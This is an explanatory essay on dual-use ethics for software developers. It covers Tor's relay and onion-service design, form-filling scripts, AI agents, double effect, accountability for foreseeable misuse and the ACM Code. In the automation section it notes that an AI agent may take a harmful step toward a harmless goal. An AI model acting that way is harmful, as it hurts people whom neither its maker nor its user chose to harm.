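# Dual-use reasoning for software developers: intent and foreseeable misuse

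## What dual use means, and the two kinds of tool that recur in the debate

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software developers face this problem when they decide what to release. For example, a developer might write a program that fills in web forms automatically. Website owners would use it to test their pages, and clerks would use it to speed up data entry. Some people would use it to flood sites with spam or open false accounts in bulk. The developer doesn't want this misuse but can predict it, and has to decide whether to publish the program for everyone, restrict it, or keep it private, which would also keep it from the testers and clerks.

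A general-purpose tool is one whose maker does not determine what people do with it. Two kinds recur in arguments about dual use. The first is anonymity networks, above all Tor, which hide who is communicating with whom online. The second is tools that automate work on computers, from simple browser scripts to AI agents.

### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

In its older sense, "dual use" describes things with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear research made the problem prominent in the 1950s because the same work could lead to power stations or bombs, according to Riebe, Schmid and Reuter in *Creative Uses of IT*. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress, with coining the term in the 1990s. Governments use this sense in export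 control, where they license which goods may leave the country and who may receive them. The European Commission's definition, which appears in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, explicitly includes software.

The newer meaning, which concerns beneficial and harmful uses, comes from biology. According to a letter in *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), it dates to 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally created a lethal form of the virus that causes mousepox. Armies were not the main worry, because a highly lethal germ is hard to control after release and so makes a poor military weapon, but an apocalyptic cult might still use one. Biologists needed a term for research that offers a clear benefit but that somebody could easily turn to harm. The World Health Organization now defines "dual-use research of concern"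 in roughly those words.

The two meanings classify uses differently. The same letter points out that a drug for post-traumatic stress is beneficial whether or not soldiers take it, and many civilian uses do harm. A 2017 explainer in The Conversation describes the first meaning as a matter of control, since a government may value both uses as long as it keeps authority over the technology, and the second as a matter of ethics.

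For software the second sense fits better, as the history of encryption shows. After the Second World War, encryption was mostly a military product, and the United States restricted trade in it. Then the web spread, civilians needed encryption too, and from 1992 the US government repeatedly adjusted its rules and exempted mass-market products. By then, the line between civilian and military use no longer matched any distinction a developer would want to make. Tor, which grew out of a US Navy project, is an even clearer example. Intelligence officers and journalists both have legitimate reasons to use it, while an illegal drug market that runs on it is entirely civilian.

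The beneficial/harmful sense is too broad, because it covers almost everything. Kanetake, writing on export control, gives the example of a golf club, which can be sporting equipment or a bludgeon depending on who holds it. The philosopher John Forge proposes a narrower definition, under which an item is dual use only if there is a sufficiently high risk that somebody will make a weapon with it or use it as one. This largely excludes the golf club, but it also excludes spam, fraud and stalking, which are a large part of what developers worry about. Likelihood and scale are a more useful limit for software, since a form-filling program can reach thousands of sites overnight, while a golf club injures one person at a time.

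Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that both pairings are too simple, because the uses of tools and data change from one setting to another. Williams-Jones values the concept of dual use because it shifts attention from the maker's intent to who can notice a risk and act on it.

### Intended, foreseen, foreseeable

Philosophers disagree about how much a good intention excuses, but discussing the question requires terms for how an effect relates to what the maker wanted, knew or should have known. The table applies these terms to the form-filling program. The definitions of recklessness and negligence follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes.

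| Term | Meaning | The form-filling program |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | The maker aims at it, as an end or as a means | Testers find faults in their websites sooner |
| Foreseen effect | The maker expects it without aiming at it | The developer expects some spam and regrets it |
| Foreseeable effect | A reasonably careful maker would have expected it, whether or not this one did | Resellers buy up concert tickets in bulk, as they had with similar programs; the developer never thought of it |
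| Unforeseeable effect | Even a reasonably careful maker would not have expected it | A hidden fault in one clinic's booking page wipes the day's appointments when a form arrives faster than anyone can type |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | Warned that the program is knocking small charities' sites offline, the developer removes its speed limit to attract more users |
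| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk, where the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care | The developer releases the program with no speed limit, never having asked what that would do to a small site |

An effect that is a means to a developer's goal counts as intended, even if the developer takes no pleasure in it. If a developer set off a wave of spam to advertise a program's power, the spam would be intended, although the goal was publicity.

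Under the Code, a person who foresees a harm is reckless only if the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable, a judgment that considers the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew. A developer who expects some spam, weighs it against the benefit to testers, and builds in a speed limit may have acted properly. Whether a harm is foreseeable, however, does not depend on what the developer actually thought of, so failing to think of ticket resellers is no defence. What is foreseeable also changes over time. Once the clinic's accident is public knowledge, a similar accident with the next release of the program is foreseeable.

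### How Tor works

Anyone who opens a website in the ordinary way reveals their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to the site's operator. Their internet provider can see which site they are visiting. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their source, destination, size or timing, and an observer can infer a good deal from these, a practice known as traffic analysis.

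In 1995 David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson of the US Naval Research Laboratory started work on onion routing, a way to prevent it. The Tor network went live in October 2002 with its code under a free licence, according to the Tor Project's *History*, and the Tor Project, a nonprofit, has maintained it since 2006. The network consists of relays, which are volunteer-run servers that pass on encrypted traffic. It has thousands of them, and an average of more than 4 million people were using it at any given moment between January and September 2026, according to *Tor is Powered by you*, a Tor Project post by arturom (2026).

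A connection goes through these steps:

1. The Tor software on the user's computer downloads information about the network from a set of trusted directory servers and picks three relays. The choice is random but favours relays with more bandwidth.
2. It connects to the first relay, extends the connection through the first to the second, and then through the second to the third. It agrees a separate encryption key with each.
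3. It wraps each message in three layers of encryption, one per key. The layers give onion routing its name.
4. Each relay strips off one layer, which reveals where to send the message next. The third relay, called the exit relay, strips off the last layer and passes the message to the website.
5. Replies return along the same path. After about ten minutes, the software sends new requests over a new path.

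The first relay's operator can therefore see the user's address but not the website. The middle relay's operator can see only the relays on either side. The exit relay's operator can see the website but not the user, and can also read the message if nothing else encrypts it, as the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2021) points out.

When somebody sends a ransom note or downloads a pirated film through Tor, the complaint goes to the volunteer who runs the exit relay, because the website records that relay's address as the source of the traffic. The Tor Project's *Understanding potential complaints and best practices for operating an exit relay* tells operators to expect such complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advises people who are not ready for them to run a middle relay, and EFF's *The Tor Challenge* also covers possible police attention. Operators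 can limit their exposure with an exit policy, which specifies the outside connections their relay will make. So part of the burden of misuse that Tor's makers could foresee falls on people who neither designed the network nor misused it.

Tor's protection holds only against an observer at a single point, so the Tor Project's *What Tor is, how it works, and why people use it* goes too far in claiming that neither an eavesdropper nor a compromised relay can link the two ends of a connection. *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006), by Dingledine and Mathewson, two of Tor's original developers, explains that an attacker who watches both ends can easily link the parties by matching the timing of messages. Other networks defend against this by delaying messages, which suits email, but few people will wait half an hour for a web page. Tor's designers chose speed and did not plan to defend against an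 observer who sees all traffic in and out of the network, as *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) notes.

### Onion services

Tor ordinarily hides a website's visitors. An onion service also hides where the website's server is, and people can reach the site only through Tor. The Tor Project explains the mechanism with the example of a newspaper that wants to receive anonymous tips.

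The newspaper's server first builds Tor connections to several relays and sets them up as introduction points. It then publishes a signed notice listing them in a directory spread across the Tor network. The service's web address is a cryptographic key, which a visitor's software uses to check that the notice really comes from the newspaper. Next, the source's software picks a relay as a meeting place, called the rendezvous point, and gives it a one-time secret. It sends the secret and the location of the meeting place to the newspaper through an introduction point. The newspaper's server then connects to the meeting place through its own relays and presents the secret to complete the connection. The connection runs through six relays, three chosen by each side, and neither side learns the other's location.

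According to Collier's *The Secret History of Tor*, the BBC and Facebook both run onion versions of their sites for people under authoritarian governments. The same mechanism makes online markets for illegal goods very difficult for authorities to take down.

### Why the crowd matters

Two careful people are enough for encryption, but anonymity needs a crowd. In an example from Dingledine and Mathewson, an eavesdropper knows that Alice, Bob and Carol are connected to the network, and the system works if the eavesdropper cannot tell which of them is in touch with Dave. Researchers call the set of people who might plausibly be responsible the anonymity set. Dingledine and Mathewson add that each member must be roughly equally plausible. If an attacker is 98% sure that it was Alice and gives Bob and Carol 1% each, the set still has three members but Alice is barely hidden. Shannon entropy, a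 standard measure of uncertainty, captures the difference. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three equally likely suspects, and about 0.16 bits for the lopsided case, which is equivalent to hiding among 1.1 people.

The Navy could not keep Tor to itself, because every connection on a private network would point back to the organisation that owned it. Collier's *Infrastructural power*, a study of the people who build and run Tor, describes how the naval researchers wanted to hide their traffic among a large volume of innocuous traffic. The users also need to be varied, because a thousand members of one political party would hide each other's names but still reveal their politics. Dingledine and Mathewson observed that each cancer survivor who joins makes the network safer for human rights activists, while each petty hacker makes it worse for everyone, since a bad reputation attracts powerful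 attackers.

In a survey of more than 50,000 Tor Browser users, 53% wanted to avoid surveillance by their internet provider and 44% wanted to get around government censorship (pavel, 2026, *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!*). The respondents chose to answer a Tor Project questionnaire, and the figures don't measure how much misuse there is. If the developers admitted only people they had checked, the network would be smaller and more uniform, and would protect those people less.

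### Tools that automate work on computers

Automation tools let one person do the work of many. The simplest are scripts that control a web browser. Somebody writes a list of instructions (open this page, type this name, press this button) and the computer carries them out as fast as the site allows. Developers run such scripts to check that a website still works after a change, but a very similar script can post spam on somebody else's site.

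Penetration testing means breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Testers rely on offensive security tools, software written to carry out or simulate attacks. The owner's permission separates a test from a crime here, and the program runs the same way with or without it. The Conversation identifies a third sense of dual use, use for both offence and defence, that suits this case well. Its example is Project Clear Vision, in which American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological weapons and described the work as defensive.

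Regulators have found the distinction hard to define. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to intrusion software, meaning tools that get past a computer's defences and extract data. According to Riebe and colleagues, security companies objected that the definition was vague enough to endanger research on protective tools. The rules make exceptions for several kinds of ordinary engineering software.

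An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists four features: the system keeps track of its state between interactions, makes plans of several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without human approval of each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by their repeating loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A script that tests a sign-up page breaks when a button moves, but an agent with the same job can look for the button, notice that no confirmation email has arrived, and try another route "without relying on pre-defined behavioral scripts", in the words of *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025).

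*ASTELD* borrows a five-level scale of autonomy that runs from level 1, where every action needs an instruction, to level 5, where no human oversees the work. It places OpenClaw, the agent in its case study, as high as level 4, where the agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

Agents differ from scripts in two ways that matter to the toolmaker. First, the user of an agent needs to know only the goal, whereas the author of a script has to know the steps. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) summarises literature arguing that language models reduce the cost and expertise required for harmful activity such as scams. They do the same for harmless work, such as a clerk processing forms. Second, an agent may take a harmful step towards a harmless goal, so that neither its maker nor its user chose the harm. The maker can foresee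 that this will sometimes happen, but not where.

### How software differs from a weapon or a pathogen

Much of the thinking about dual use comes from nuclear physics and biology, where there is something physical to guard. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and a dangerous germ needs a laboratory and people trained to handle it. Software has no comparable physical barrier. Copying it costs almost nothing, and its author cannot recall copies once strangers have them. Righetti and Boulanin make a similar contrast for robotics: few actors besides states can produce nuclear or biological weapons, but any motivated individual or group can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs, free software and shop-bought parts. Software on its own does not require even those parts.

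The maker also seldom knows the users. A company that exports laboratory equipment knows its customers' names and addresses, while the author of a free download may know only how many times it was downloaded. Tor is the extreme case. The Tor Project states in *How to contribute bandwidth to Tor safely* that it removes bad relays but "cannot and do[es] not monitor individual users' activity by design". For AI agents, the maker's knowledge depends on who runs the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers has customer accounts and can inspect requests, but it loses both if it publishes the model for others to run.

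Some scholars conclude that the comparison with weapons is a mistake. Riebe and colleagues cite Lin's argument that information technology should not count as dual use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, since communication and information have no specific use and do no direct harm. The argument has some merit. Software rarely kills, and the American legal definition of weapons of mass destruction leaves out cyber weapons, although sabotage of critical infrastructure could cost many lives. But the argument addresses only how bad a single misuse is likely to be, not the number of misuses, which free copying and unknown users increase. Free copying also helps defenders, because a repair or a protective tool spreads as easily as an attack.

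## Whether good intentions excuse harm that could be foreseen

Tor's developers expect some people to use it to sell drugs or send threats, though they don't want this. Philosophers disagree about how much a developer's good intentions matter when the developer can foresee the harm.

The best-known position is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect when causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they aim only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Modern discussions often compare a bomber who attacks a city to kill civilians and break the enemy's morale with one who attacks a military target, knowing that the same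 number of civilians will die nearby. Many people think that only the attack on the military target can be permissible.

Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids intentionally killing an innocent person. In a weaker, secular version, a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means to an end.

Neither version excuses every unintended harm. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may want only to relieve the pain, but that does not justify the death.

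### The four conditions, applied to an anonymity tool

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* sets four conditions that an act must meet. Suppose a developer is about to publish a free anonymity tool like Tor and expects some users to commit fraud with it.

The act must be good in itself, or at least morally neutral. Publishing software that hides who is talking to whom passes this test easily. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), security researchers have overwhelmingly defended such tools, because the function that criminals abuse also protects dissidents, journalists and victims. Breaking into a hospital's computers to advertise the tool would fail the test, however good the tool was.

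The developer must not intend the harm. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke suggests checking this by asking whether the agent would still achieve their aim if, against expectation, the harm did not happen. If every fraudster deleted the tool, it would still protect journalists. The fraudsters' traffic helps to hide other users, because anonymity needs a crowd, but the developer needs only the traffic and would be better off if it came from students and gardeners instead. A developer who markets the tool to fraud gangs because their subscriptions pay for it is in a different position, since that plan fails if the gangs leave.

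This condition also requires the developer to avoid the harm if the good can be achieved without it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. For an anonymity network, this might mean letting relay operators refuse certain kinds of connection, although this would also block some honest users' connections. It could hardly mean checking every user's identity, because the tool exists to hide identities.

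Under the doctrine, the harm must not be the means of achieving the good. Encryption and relays protect the journalists, and the fraud contributes nothing to that protection. By contrast, a developer might publish a break-in tool in the hope that a wave of thefts will force companies to repair their systems. Better security would be a real benefit, but the thefts would be the means of achieving it, so the doctrine rules out the plan.

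Finally, the good must be important enough to compensate for the harm. The ethicist Peter Cataldo lists five things to consider: how bad the harm is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. With an anonymity tool, some fraud is almost certain, which counts against publishing it. But some of the fraudsters would have used another tool, so their frauds depend only partly on this one, and each fraud also requires a decision by someone else.

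Critics complain that this last condition is vague, and that the real justification comes from whatever principle explains why a particular harm is acceptable. The complaint is reasonable for software, because most developers don't want anybody to come to harm and don't rely on harm to reach their goals, so they meet the other conditions almost automatically. Whether they may publish then depends on how the good compares with the harm, and judging that requires evidence about how people actually use the tool.

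### When somebody else does the harm

Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, treats double effect and dual use as closely related, since dual-use work is meant to do good and has foreseeable bad effects. Briggle adds that in practice risk assessment and similar exercises give better guidance than the doctrine of double effect. Uniacke doubts that the two ideas are so closely related.

Uniacke's standard case of double effect is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing, and will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The harm is direct, highly probable and unavoidable. People who publish dual-use research usually can't say how probable misuse is, and misuse will happen only if someone else chooses it. She concludes that dual-use dilemmas are not typical cases of double effect.

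The contrast in probability is weaker for popular software. A biologist may wonder whether anybody will misuse a particular paper, but a network with millions of users, such as Tor, is practically certain to carry some crime. Tor's developers can't predict who will commit it or who the victims will be.

The other person's choice is harder to deal with. Uniacke examines it through three more cases:

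- The driver swerves, and the car hits the pedestrian only because somebody else jostles the pedestrian into its path.
- The Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless the speaker reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and the speaker refuses.
- A bartender takes the job knowing that, despite all due care, some customer will eventually drive drunk and may injure or kill someone.

In all three cases, somebody foresees a harm that involves another person's action, and Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine couldn't apply. But publishing dual-use work is more like serving the drink than refusing to talk, because the bartender supplies the drink, whereas refusing to talk does not give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone.

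Uniacke argues that people are accountable for someone else's harmful act if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or the opportunity. Uniacke presents these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether people can be accountable in other ways. An accountable person must consider the harm when deciding what to do, must be able to justify having enabled it, and deserves some blame if they can't. They must also try to prevent it, and this duty is stronger than the general duty to prevent wrongdoing by strangers.

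The developer of an anonymity tool meets both conditions. On this account, users' free choices do not release the developer from the duty to try to prevent harm, though how much of the blame passes to those users is a separate dispute. What the duty requires depends on what the developer can see. A bartender can refuse another drink to a customer who is slurring. Tor's developers can't see their users, so they have to act through the design of the software and the rules for relays. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers is much closer to the bartender, because it can inspect requests and close accounts.

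Uniacke also points out that the doctrine determines only whether an act is permissible. A developer who meets every condition may publish the tool but has no duty to, and may reasonably decide to work on something else.

### Objections to the distinction

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so for them the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it does not matter in itself. A fraud victim loses the same money whether the toolmaker wanted the fraud, expected it or never thought about it. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect reply that if only the number of people saved mattered, it would be acceptable to use an innocent person as a human shield to protect a larger group. Thomas Douglas, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's volume, describes a compromise in which the agent calculates the expected value of each option but weights each outcome by whether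 they intend it as well as by its probability.

This dispute matters less for toolmakers than for bombers. When a developer with ordinary motives decides whether to publish, all the likely harms are unintended, so both sides have to weigh them against the benefits. The two sides disagree about a developer who publishes in the hope of causing a wave of thefts. A consequentialist could approve if the thefts were few and the repairs they prompted were valuable enough.

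#### Closeness

Another objection is that people can describe their intentions so narrowly that they hardly ever intend harm. Attackers who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could argue that they intend only to make the files unreadable and collect the money, and that any suffering is a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that on such a narrow reading the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive". The common-sense response is that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death, a saying from the Talmud that opens Fischer, Ravizza and Copp's *Quinn on Double Effect*. Defenders of the doctrine therefore need a rule for when a harm is too close to what the agent intends to count as a side effect, and Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, acknowledges that such a rule is extremely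 hard to state.

The philosopher Warren Quinn instead asked whether the harm comes at least partly from the agent deliberately involving the victims in something in order to achieve a goal through their involvement. He called this direct agency and thought that it needs more justification than harm to people who play no part in the plan. The ransomware attackers meet this test even if they don't want anybody to suffer, because their plan needs victims. The goals of Tor's developers don't depend on the people whom criminals harm through the network.

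In other cases, Quinn's test counts some permissible acts as direct agency. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because it is a patient's only hope deliberately involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation contributed to the death. The doctrine then can't explain why the operation was permissible.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, suggests relying on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as a given action. By that standard, locking a hospital's files is an attack on the hospital, whatever the attackers tell themselves. Philosophers have not settled on any of these replies. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the objection is strongest when put as a dilemma, which remains unsolved.

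Most general-purpose tools don't raise this difficulty, because their makers need nothing from the people who get hurt. It matters most for tools whose value depends on unwilling targets. A seller who advertises that a bulk-messaging program gets past spam filters can hardly claim that annoying the recipients is incidental.

#### Who counts as intending harm

A further objection comes from experiments. In work published in 2003 and 2006, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In his best-known example, a company chairman approves a profitable programme without caring how it will affect the environment. Most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but few say the chairman helped it intentionally if the effect is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar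 comparison, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. Observers may be more likely to say that this person intended the death if the purpose was to save a rare wildflower than if it was to save five people.

If moral judgments influence what people think someone intended, then those judgments of intention can't serve as neutral evidence for the moral ones. A person who thinks that anonymity networks do more harm than good is more likely to say that their developers mean to shelter criminals, and may then condemn the developers for it. But the finding concerns how observers describe intentions, and a developer's plan can be partly inspected. Funding records, advertising and design choices can help answer Uniacke's question of whether the plan would survive without the harm. If a developer lives on subscriptions from fraud gangs, the plan depends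 on the fraud, whatever observers think of anonymity.

### Negligence, recklessness and how much to ask

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas approaches responsibility without the doctrine. She starts from the everyday view that people answer for some effects they did not intend, and borrows two definitions from Joel Feinberg. Somebody who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, while somebody who creates one unknowingly, but through their own fault, is negligent. These definitions are less strict than those in the *Model Penal Code*, which require a gross departure from normal conduct. In Douglas's example, a landowner burns off brush in a dry summer and the fire spreads. The landowner was negligent if they never thought about controlling the fire, and reckless if they saw the danger and went ahead anyway.

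Douglas applies the ideas of negligence and recklessness to research. According to the argument in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, it is negligent not to think about plausible unintended effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing. The same question arises in software. Bowness's *When should innovation take an ethical pause?* lists the topics of a panel Douglas joined, including whether a programmer should worry about malicious hackers hijacking her code.

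Taken literally, the blunt version is too strong. Feinberg's definition of recklessness covers only unreasonable risks, and Douglas herself gives the example of speeding through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital. A developer who foresees a little spam, judges that the benefit to website testers far outweighs it, and publishes without further safeguards has recognised an effect and done nothing, but may still have made a reasonable choice. The phrase better fits the severe harms Douglas discusses in the same piece, such as the release of a more dangerous virus.

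Some scientists have claimed to be exempt from responsibility for foreseeable harm. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that research is too valuable for society to burden scientists with such worries. Douglas answers that people do not value knowledge above all else, since they would not hand over their children for chemical experiments. She also argues that outsiders can't take over the responsibility, because many of the important decisions arise in the details of the research. Before the first plutonium bomb test, the physicists themselves asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that it could not. Outside supervisors would need authority over every such decision, so scientists who want to keep their autonomy have to keep the responsibility.

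Developers who publish their own software have even more autonomy than scientists, since they often need nobody's permission. But Douglas's argument also relies on scientists being best placed to see the risks, and this is less true of developers. The author of a form-filling program understands the code but may know nothing about how ticket resellers work.

One worry is that Douglas asks too much. A volunteer who writes software in the evenings has no ethics board to consult, and the list of possible misuses has no obvious end. Briggle cites the philosopher Stanley Rosen, who argued that the demand for complete safety is absurd because it would require people to abolish science and then destroy all children, since any child might grow up to discover something dangerous.

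Douglas's standard covers only what a reasonable person in the same position would foresee, and she expects most research to continue, sometimes with changes. The effort required grows with the capacity to do harm, as people take more care driving a lorry than riding a bicycle. An hour spent reading about the abuse of similar programs might be enough for the form-filling program, but a developer about to publish an offensive security tool should do much more.

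Sharing the work of anticipating harm would also help. Douglas, in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, argues that a scientific community has more demanding minimum duties than any one of its members. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) similarly proposes that researchers who build text-generating software need not make ethics the focus of their work but should keep up with current best practice. It acknowledges that full-time academics have time for this that others lack.

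These answers address most of the worry if the community does its part, but there is reason to doubt that it does. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a study of research on the security of language technology, found that most papers considered misuse only as an afterthought, if at all. This is a problem for the reasonable-person standard, because if courts or colleagues judge developers by what their peers normally do, and the peers normally do nothing, nobody counts as negligent. The standard therefore has to be what a careful developer would do, even if few developers in the field meet it.

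### Unintended harm in the ACM Code of Ethics

Professional codes are one way for a community to set such a standard. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading association of computing professionals and researchers, deals with harm mainly in Principle 1.2 of its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (ACM, 2018). Under this principle, people who mean well can still do harm, and those responsible for unintended harm must "undo or mitigate" it as far as they can. Those responsible for harm that is an intentional part of a system must ensure that it is ethically justified. Both groups must minimise the harm. According to the code, the first step in avoiding harm is to consider carefully how decisions might affect everyone concerned.

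A case study in the same booklet shows what ACM means by intentional harm. A fictional company, Rogue Services, hosts criminal software and refuses every request to stop, so security experts write a self-spreading program to destroy the criminal services on its network. ACM considers the damage intentional but justifiable, because other approaches had failed and the target was clearly malicious. The experts must also confine the program to Rogue's systems and take precautions to protect its innocent customers.

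Principle 1.2 has no separate category for harm that developers expect but don't want. Crime on an anonymity network counts as unintended harm, just as harm from an accidental fault would. The duty to undo harm is hard to carry out once strangers have copies of the software, so developers who offer a free download have to do nearly all of the work of preventing harm before release.

Three other principles deal with prediction more directly. Under Principle 2.5, the makers of a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Under Principle 2.9, on security, "the best option may be to not implement the system" where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. Almost every general-purpose tool has predictable misuse, so without the word "may" the principle would rule out almost all of them. Under Principle 3.7, leaders whose systems have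 become part of society's infrastructure should keep monitoring how society uses them. Tor's developers can't monitor individuals, but they can study the network as a whole.

The Code doesn't explain how to choose between such principles. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the committee behind it, described the Code in ACM's announcement as a basis for ethical decisions, not an algorithm for making them.

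Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, criticises the principle for borrowing the distinction between intended and unintended harm from the doctrine of double effect while leaving out proportionality. The third draft required members to minimise only unintended harm, and a note explained that its new sentence on intentional harm was meant to clarify that members could work in the defence industry. Becker gives the example of a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb. Because the deaths from the hydrogen bomb would be intended, the draft did not require the team to minimise them. ACM removed this flaw by changing the final text to cover all harm.

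Becker's other objections still apply. The Code requires members to justify intentional harm but lets them judge their own justification, whereas medical researchers need approval from an ethics board. Becker also observes that unintended harm often goes unnoticed, and that people cannot minimise harm they have not noticed. The duty to look for harm therefore comes before the duty to reduce it, a view close to Douglas's account of negligence.

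### What intention still decides

Suppose Ana and Ben publish identical anonymity programs on the same day. Ana wants to protect journalists. Ben hopes to help fraudsters, although he knows that journalists will benefit too. If the benefits to journalists justify publishing Ana's program, they seem to justify publishing Ben's. It would be strange to demand that Ben withdraw his program, which journalists rely on, but let Ana keep hers available.

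In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) explains this by separating whether an act is permissible from whether the person decided on it in the right way. He thinks the doctrine of double effect is appealing only because people confuse the two. Ben may have done something permissible, but his reasons show that he is willing to see strangers defrauded, which is a good reason to blame him and to stop treating him as a trusted colleague.

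Intentions can still affect permissibility indirectly, as Lillehammer (2010) sets out in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. Intentions help predict consequences. Ben is more likely than Ana to ignore reports of fraud and to add whatever features the fraudsters request, so his intention is a reason not to leave him in charge of the program, and perhaps to expect more harm from its release. Intentions also matter when other people rely on them. If Ben gets volunteers to run relays by telling them that the network is for journalists, he wrongs them because he deceives them.

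Lillehammer thinks Scanlon goes too far. Suppose somebody reveals a friend's failure in a talent contest purely to humiliate the friend. The aim is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and it seems enough to explain why the act is wrong. Writing a program to torment a former partner would be comparable. Publishing a general-purpose tool for strangers is rarely defined by such an aim, so Scanlon's view is more convincing there than for acts in general.

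*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes basing safeguards for deceptive algorithms on what the research could enable, whatever its purpose. For example, a game character that deceives players to train their judgment could use the same mechanism to manipulate people outside the game, so its harmless purpose does not reduce the safeguards.

What is permissible can also change while the developer's intention stays the same. Suppose that two years after the release, Ana learns that journalists have moved to a better tool and that most of her remaining users are fraudsters. It may no longer be permissible for her to keep the program running.

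## How far a toolmaker answers for what users do

Suppose somebody uses the form-filling program to open hundreds of accounts in other people's names. The user deserves blame. The developer supplied the means for this kind of fraud and could have foreseen it, so on Uniacke's account the developer had a duty to try to prevent it. It is a separate question how much responsibility the developer bears for the fraud itself when the user freely chose to commit it.

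### The neutral tool and the free user

Some developers would say that toolmakers aren't responsible for what users do. They argue that only the use of a tool is good or bad, since the same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. The harm also depends on another person's free choice. The fraudster picked the victims and could have stopped at any point, while the developer knew nothing about it. If supplying something that a crime needs were enough to make the supplier responsible, the makers of keyboards and operating systems would be partly responsible for every online fraud, which hardly anybody believes.

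Few philosophers explicitly defend the neutrality of tools, but Pitt (2014) does in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. He argues that if values were part of an object, people could find them by examining it, and they can't. One of his examples is a set of bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly built too low for buses to keep Black residents away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that even if it is true, the engineering drawings show only a number for the height, just as they do for the depth of the roadbed.

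Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, argues that a feature can reveal a value if it serves a morally significant function and has no other reasonable justification. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, mentions city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them. Software features rarely reveal a value so clearly. A form-filling program has to type quickly whether it is testing a site or flooding it. A setting that gets bulk messages past spam filters is more suspect, but a company testing its own filter might want it too.

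A tool can also make some acts easier than others without embodying any value. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun turns whoever holds it into a potential gunman. Boaz Miller doubts this is true of everyone. He carried a rifle through three years of non-combat military service and found it much like a heavy broomstick. When software makes an act easier, the effect doesn't depend on how the user feels. A program that cuts the time needed to send ten thousand messages from weeks to minutes makes spam easier for anyone who wants to send it.

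A tool's neutrality does not by itself clear its maker of responsibility for misuse. A shopkeeper does wrong by selling an ordinary knife to a customer who has just named the person they plan to stab. The maker's defence must therefore rest on the user's free choice, but free choices are often predictable across a large group. Banks don't know which customers will attempt fraud this year, but they know that some will and prepare for it. Developers can likewise add a rate limit without knowing which users will send spam.

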